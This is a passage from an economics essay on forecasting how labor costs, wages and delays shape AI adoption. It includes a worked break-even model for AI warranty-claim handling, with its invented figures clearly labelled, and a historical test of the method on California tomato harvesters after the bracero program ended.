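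Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
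| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Forecasters were most wrong about what AI could do. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem around 2054, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Forecasts of AI's use at work were much more accurate, and forecasts of its effect on the whole economy were about right. Moving every forecast date forward equally in response to Todd's findings would therefore probably put job losses too early.

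Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were, according to TechInformed's summary of a government working paper.

Patel argued in December 2025 that AI companies would earn trillions of dollars if their systems were as capable as people, and predicted hundreds of billions a year by 2030. Revenue is ahead of that schedule. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September 2026. Growth could still slow, since OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But the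 two companies' combined revenue would need to grow by only about 75 percent in four years to reach $200 billion.

AI revenues are still far from trillions, so Patel could maintain that something important is missing. But revenue measures what employers pay for AI, not the value of the work it does. In the biologist's slides example, the lab pays 50 cents to run the model and saves $2.50 of the biologist's time. If competition keeps prices that low, AI could replace $5 trillion of work a year and earn its developers only $1 trillion. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work. AI could also earn high revenue without replacing anyone.

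### How AI could weaken the case for more AI

San found that harvesting patents increased most for the crops that had lost the most braceros, and points out that AI could set off the same process in reverse. If AI does work that people used to do, labor becomes abundant, wages fall, and employers have less to gain by automating the remaining jobs. San expects this to limit both the long-run growth of AI technology and the unemployment AI causes.

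A machine that costs $2,000 a year to supply and replaces a worker paid $2,500 can earn its inventor at most $500. If wages fall by 10 percent, to $2,250, that profit halves to $250. But if the cost of supplying the machine also falls by half, to $1,000, the profit rises to $1,250 despite the lower wage. Lower wages therefore discourage invention most for robots and other equipment whose costs fall slowly, and less for software that quickly becomes cheaper.

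It also depends on AI actually lowering wages, which may not happen at first. In Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, producing anything requires many tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them, Φ. Early automation raises wages because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which the economy still needs. Later, too many people are competing for too few tasks, and wages fall. Labor remains scarce only while

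K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, such as computers, and L is the amount of labor. If the two are equal, labor stops being scarce once machines can do half the tasks. With three times as much capital, this happens at three-quarters.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's wage formula to both cases, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Wages start at 1.00.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with equal capital and labor | Wage with three times as much capital |
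|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 1.46 | 1.81 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When machines can do half the tasks, wages are either at their starting level or more than twice as high, depending on how much people have invested. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulations, wages collapse if machines can do every task within five or 20 years. If a burst of automation leaves a long list of harder tasks, wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up. If enough hard tasks always remain, wages can keep rising forever.

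When wages fall so far that a person and a machine cost the same for the same work, employers have no reason to prefer the machine, and in the model people keep doing some tasks that machines could do. Falling horse prices slowed the spread of tractors in a similar way. AI could therefore remain partly unused even if it worked perfectly and no laws or office routines slowed its adoption.

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation advances at a fixed pace whatever happens to wages, so the model doesn't include San's feedback. Combining the two suggests that wages would encourage automation while they are rising and discourage it after they peak. Since so few businesses report any effect on employment from AI, most workers' wages have probably not reached that peak, though junior programmers' wages may be closer to it.

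### Whether scarce workers speed up AI adoption

Economists have good evidence that expensive labor leads factories to buy robots. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders between 1992 and 2021. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent of its average rate, for example from 5 percent of plants to 5.4 percent. Fortune (2026) describes similar findings from Turkey, China and Germany.

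The closest evidence on office technology is about spending on computers and software. Dai and Qiu found in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* that American workplaces added between $10,328 and $66,808 a year to their technology budgets in the three years after a large increase in their state's minimum wage. Employment fell slightly, and fell more where employers had stronger reasons to automate.

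None of these studies is about generative AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether labor shortages, minimum wages or visa limits make employers adopt AI sooner, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether the central finding from the farm record applies to AI.

The effect may be smaller for two reasons. Minimum wages mostly affect jobs in shops, kitchens and warehouses, while AI has spread fastest in well-paid office work. The cost of AI also changes much more than wages do. For the laboratory with a custom-built system, a 10 percent raise for the biologist lowers the break-even size from 10,000 slides a year to about 8,900, while halving the fixed cost lowers it to 5,000.

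Researchers could test this with existing Census Bureau data on AI use by state and by industry. They could compare how much restaurants or call centers use AI in states that raised their minimum wage and in states that did not. A sudden limit on visas for foreign programmers would more closely resemble the end of the bracero program, because it would remove workers from a job that AI can already partly do. Firms that had relied on those visas should then adopt coding agents faster than similar firms that had not, unless they can move the work abroad.

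## A worked forecast from capability to deployment

Researchers have not yet measured how labor costs affect AI adoption, but the break-even formula can turn assumptions into a testable forecast. This section applies the formula to the handling of warranty claims at manufacturers, using invented figures. An employee reads a customer's claim, looks up the purchase, decides whether to pay and writes a reply. The example assumes that an AI system can already do most of this.

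Connecting the system to a firm's records and maintaining it costs $60,000 a year. It saves half an hour of staff time on each claim, and staff cost the firm $40 an hour, so the saving is $20. The firm pays $1 a claim for computing. It also loses $9 a claim to checking and errors, made up of $4 for six minutes of an employee's time and an average of $5 for wrong decisions. With claims in place of acres, the break-even size is

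$60,000 / ($20 − $1 − $9) = 6,000 claims a year

### How many firms would gain

The number of firms that would gain depends on how many claims each one handles. Assume that the yearly volumes are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median firm handles 3,000 claims and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, so about two-thirds of firms handle between 1,100 and 8,200. The share of firms above the break-even size, A*, is

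1 − Φ(ln(A*/3,000))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For 6,000 claims, this gives 24 percent.

| Change (all figures invented) | Break-even size | Firms that gain | Share of all claims at those firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 24% | 62% |
| Computing costs a tenth as much | 5,500 | 27% | 65% |
| Wages rise 20 percent | 4,290 | 36% | 74% |
| Checking and errors cost $3 | 3,750 | 41% | 78% |
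| Integration costs half as much | 3,000 | 50% | 84% |

The last column is much higher than the one before it because large firms handle most of the claims. Tractors likewise supplied most of the draft power on American farms long before most farms had one. A forecast of AI use should therefore specify whether it measures the share of firms using AI or the share of work done with it.

The row for higher wages slightly overstates their effect because it leaves the cost of checking unchanged. If the employees who check the claims also get the raise, the break-even size is about 4,550 claims and 34 percent of firms gain.

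### When cheaper computing would matter more

Cheaper computing has the smallest effect because computing accounts for only $1 of the $10 that each claim costs the firm. Free computing would raise the gain only from $10 to $11 a claim. But an agent that works on each claim for a long time could cost far more to run. If computing cost $8 a claim, the gain would be only $3, the break-even size would be 20,000 claims, and 3 percent of firms would benefit. A tenfold cut in the price of computing would then lower the break-even size to about 5,900 claims and raise the share of firms that benefit to 25 percent.

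A firm could also use cheaper computing to improve accuracy. After a tenfold price cut, it could spend the same dollar on ten attempts at each claim and have staff check only the claims where the answers differed. If this reduced the cost of checking and errors to $3, the break-even size would fall to 3,750.

Blueberry growers have a similar problem with errors, and many still pick by hand. According to the Center for Immigration Studies, hand picking typically costs 50 cents a pound and machine picking 20 cents or less. But fresh berries sell for about $2 a pound and frozen ones for less than $1. If the machine leaves about 30 percent of a fresh crop fit only for freezing, the lost revenue cancels the savings on picking.

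### From profitable to actual use

Firms don't all buy a system as soon as it would save them money. A simple way to include the delay is to assume that a fixed fraction, k, of the firms that would gain but have not yet adopted do so each year:

U(t+1) = U(t) + k × (P(t) − U(t))

P is the share of firms that would gain from using the system, and U is the share that use it. Firms wait two years on average if k is 50 percent, and nearly seven if it is 15 percent.

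The other inputs also change over time. In the slow case below, wages stay flat, perhaps because AI is reducing demand for this kind of worker.

| Invented assumption | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Rise 3% a year | Stay flat |
| Computing cost | Halves every year | Halves every year |
| Checking and errors | Fall 30% a year | Fall 10% a year |
| Integration cost | Falls 20% a year | Falls 5% a year |
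| Waiting firms that adopt each year (k) | 50% | 15% |

No firm uses the system at the start in either case.

| Years from start | Fast: firms that would gain | Fast: firms using it | Slow: firms that would gain | Slow: firms using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 12% | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 73% | 44% | 40% | 12% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% | 48% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 63% | 40% |

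In the fast case, the share of firms using the system rises from 10 to 90 percent in about seven years, slower than the tomato harvester spread but faster than the cotton picker did in the Southeast. In the slow case, most firms still don't use the system after ten years, even though it works from the start and computing becomes almost free.

The delay matters about as much as costs and wages do. Giving the fast case the slow case's delay would lower use after five years from 70 percent to 34. Giving it the slow case's costs and wages instead would lower use to 39 percent. Forecasters can estimate costs from price lists and trials, but they have much less evidence about how long firms will wait.

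### Allowing for a policy shock

Suppose that in the slow case, a new limit on work visas raises wages for claims staff by 20 percent at the end of the third year. Two years later, 23 percent of firms use the system, only slightly more than the 20 percent that would have used it anyway. Many more firms would gain from using it, but most of them are still waiting. If firms also can't find staff, and half of those that would gain start using the system each year, 43 percent use it by then. California's tomato growers reacted similarly. They bought few harvesters when the government raised braceros' pay in 1962, but many after it ended the program.

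A forecaster who saw a 20 percent chance of a shock like this would give a more useful forecast by reporting both outcomes and the chance of each than by averaging them. The average is 25 percent of firms using the system after five years, but neither outcome is close to that if the shock makes firms act quickly.

Policy could also slow adoption. If regulators required an employee to spend another 15 minutes on every claim, the added cost of $10 per claim would cancel the initial gain, so no firm would be large enough to benefit.

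### Tomatoes as they looked in 1963

One test of the method is to apply it to California's canning tomatoes in 1963, two years before growers began buying harvesters in large numbers. Economists at the University of California were already making this kind of calculation for other crops. Dean and Carter (1963), in *Economies of Scale in California Cling Peach Production*, estimated that machines for pruning, thinning and harvesting peaches would break even at about 55 acres. If wages rose by 25 percent, the figure would fall to between 25 and 30 acres, and if they rose by 50 percent, to between 18 and 20. In their 1959 survey, 70 percent of growers had less than 40 acres, so higher wages would have made the machines worthwhile for many more of them.

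*The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman, 2012) puts tomato harvest labor at 5.3 hours a ton by hand and 2.9 with an early machine. *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) gives a 1963 yield of 19.1 tons an acre and a price of $25.40 a ton. At that yield, a machine saved about 46 hours of labor an acre, worth about $53 at $1.15 an hour, the rate Dean and Carter used for unskilled orchard work.

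A grower in 1963 could have asked Blackwelder the price of a harvester. A few years later, Time's *Agriculture* mentioned a farmer who was part owner of "a pair of $22,000 tomato harvesters". If each one cost that much, lasted eight years and carried 6 percent interest on half its price, its fixed cost was $3,410 a year. Suppose it also cost $5 an acre to run. The largest unknown is how much more of the crop the machine would lose than hand pickers did.

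| Extra crop lost | Break-even size at $1.15 an hour | Break-even size if wages rose 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 acres | 56 acres |
| 5% | 145 acres | 93 acres |
| 10% | None, at any size | 275 acres |

According to Runsten and LeVeen, the first harvesters could cover only about 100 acres in a season. If the break-even size is above 100 acres, no grower can recover the machine's cost, because a larger farm would need a second one. If the machine lost an extra 5 percent of the crop, it was a bad purchase for every grower at 1963 wages, but after a 25 percent raise it would have just paid for itself for any grower who could use it all season.

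In 1964, 375 of the 1,072 growers, or 35 percent, had at least 100 acres of tomatoes. If growers in each size group had about the middle acreage for that group, these 375 had roughly 70 percent of the tomato acreage. So if wages rose, machines might eventually harvest as much as 70 percent of the crop.

A forecaster could not have predicted such a rise from past wages. The index of tomato workers' pay that Runsten and LeVeen reproduce was only 1 percent higher in 1963 than in 1960. The forecaster would have had to judge whether Congress would end the bracero program. By 1963 the industry was afraid of losing 80 percent of its pickers, according to UC Davis. The House of Representatives voted down a two-year extension that year, but Congress, which had often extended the program before, then allowed one more year. A forecaster who thought the program was as likely to end as to continue should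 have made two forecasts, one of rapid harvester adoption if it ended and one of hardly any if it continued.

The table shows the second forecast, assuming that growers mechanized half of the remaining suitable acreage each year from 1965.

| Year | Forecast machine share of crop | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 35% | 20% |
| 1966 | 53% | 70% |
| 1967 | 61% | 80% |
| 1968 | 66% | 92% |

The forecast would have been right that growers would buy few machines while they had braceros and many afterward. It would also have been right about the size of the raise, since tomato workers' pay rose 26 percent in 1965. But it would have overestimated machine adoption in the first year and underestimated it in the next three.

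### What the forecast would have missed

In 1965 growers could not have used many more machines than they did. Manufacturers sold 75 harvesters in 1964 and 250 in 1965, enough for roughly a quarter of the crop by Huffman's estimate. The formula, however, assumes that anyone who wants a machine can get one. A shortage of computing power, or of people who can connect AI systems to firms' records, could similarly limit AI deployment in the first year or two of a forecast.

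The later error came mostly from assuming that the growers and their farms would stay the same. Runsten and LeVeen report that some canneries bought harvesters and leased them to their growers, while others looked for new, larger growers who were willing to buy. The state's tomato acreage rose from 129,000 in 1963 to 231,300 in 1968, and most of the industry's later growth was on large, newly irrigated farms in the southern Central Valley. Growers also harvested more acres with each machine. De la Peña reports that they had over 1,450 harvesters by 1968, which works out to about 150 acres each.

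Canneries could have blocked the harvester. Almost all growers sold under contracts that specified seed type and fruit quality, so they could not switch to machine-picked tomatoes without the cannery's agreement. Some canneries paid more for machine-picked tomatoes, while others tried to pay less. A forecaster would have had to ask the largest canneries what they would accept. For warranty claims, the equivalent might be asking insurers whether they would honor decisions made by an AI system.

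The cost estimate was also poor. It implied that a grower with 100 acres would save only about 13 cents a ton after paying for the machine, assuming wages rose 25 percent and an extra 5 percent of the crop was lost. Later California studies put the saving at $5.41 to $7.47. Those studies accounted for sorters on the machines earning 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers, but this explains only about 60 cents of the difference. Hand picking probably cost growers much more than the hourly wage, partly because they also had to house and transport braceros. The forecast was right about rapid adoption partly by luck, because with an extra 6 percent of the crop lost instead of 5, the same calculation would have predicted that no grower would buy a machine even after the raise.

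If the later figures are more accurate, the harvester may already have been worth buying on many farms in 1963. In that case, canneries, doubts about the new tomato and the supply of braceros held growers back more than the formula implies. Runsten and LeVeen stress that strikes in 1960 and 1961 had made growers afraid of losing control of their workforce. A grower who fears that a strike will leave tomatoes rotting in the field may buy a machine even if it saves no money in an ordinary year.

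A forecaster who expected every crop to mechanize as tomatoes did would have done much worse, because a break-even calculation is useful only where a working machine already exists. Runsten and LeVeen studied how growers of five other California crops responded after the program ended, and only sugar beet growers responded mainly by mechanizing. Lettuce and lemon growers reorganized their crews, strawberry growers brought back sharecropping, and white asparagus production left the state.

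*Labor's Dwindling Harvest* (Barnett, Bertolucci and colleagues, 1978) later took this into account by treating a technology as feasible only if growers were using it commercially. It projected that mechanizing 13 California crops would eliminate at least 38,126 jobs at the harvest peak by 1982 and at most 128,176 by 1987. These jobs lasted six weeks on average, so even the higher figure was only about 5 percent of the state's farm employment. The Labor Department's researchers, who had counted on machines still in development, had expected almost all seasonal farm work to disappear.

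### Observations that should change a forecast

For the warranty claims, evidence about checking, integration and delay should change the forecast more than another fall in the price of computing.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Staff stop reviewing every claim and errors don't rise | Expect smaller firms to adopt sooner |
| Software companies include the connection to firms' records in their standard products | Expect a large increase among small firms |
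| Firms with 20,000 claims a year still do the work by hand after three years | Assume a longer delay |
| A regulator or insurer requires a person to approve each claim | Expect few firms to adopt, or none |
| Lawmakers reject an extension of the visas that many claims staff use | Give more weight to rapid adoption |
| Firms send the work to cheaper staff abroad | Use the foreign wage, which raises the break-even size |
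| A new model gets a higher score on a general test | Change little until errors on ordinary claims fall |

At the starting costs, a large firm with 20,000 claims would save $140,000 a year, so if many such firms have not adopted the system after three years, the price is unlikely to be the reason. Either the system makes more errors than its seller admits or something within the firms is preventing adoption. Interviews with a few of them could show which.

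Whether employers automate one job also depends on the other jobs the same workers do. After California cotton growers bought mechanical pickers, fewer workers came to the area, and the grape growers who had relied on the same people asked the university for a harvester of their own. Prune growers in Santa Clara County resisted mechanizing in the early 1960s because they thought it would make it harder to find workers for other fruit, such as apricots. A manufacturer might likewise keep its claims staff because it needs them to answer the phones. It would then save much less than $20 a claim, however well the AI system worked.
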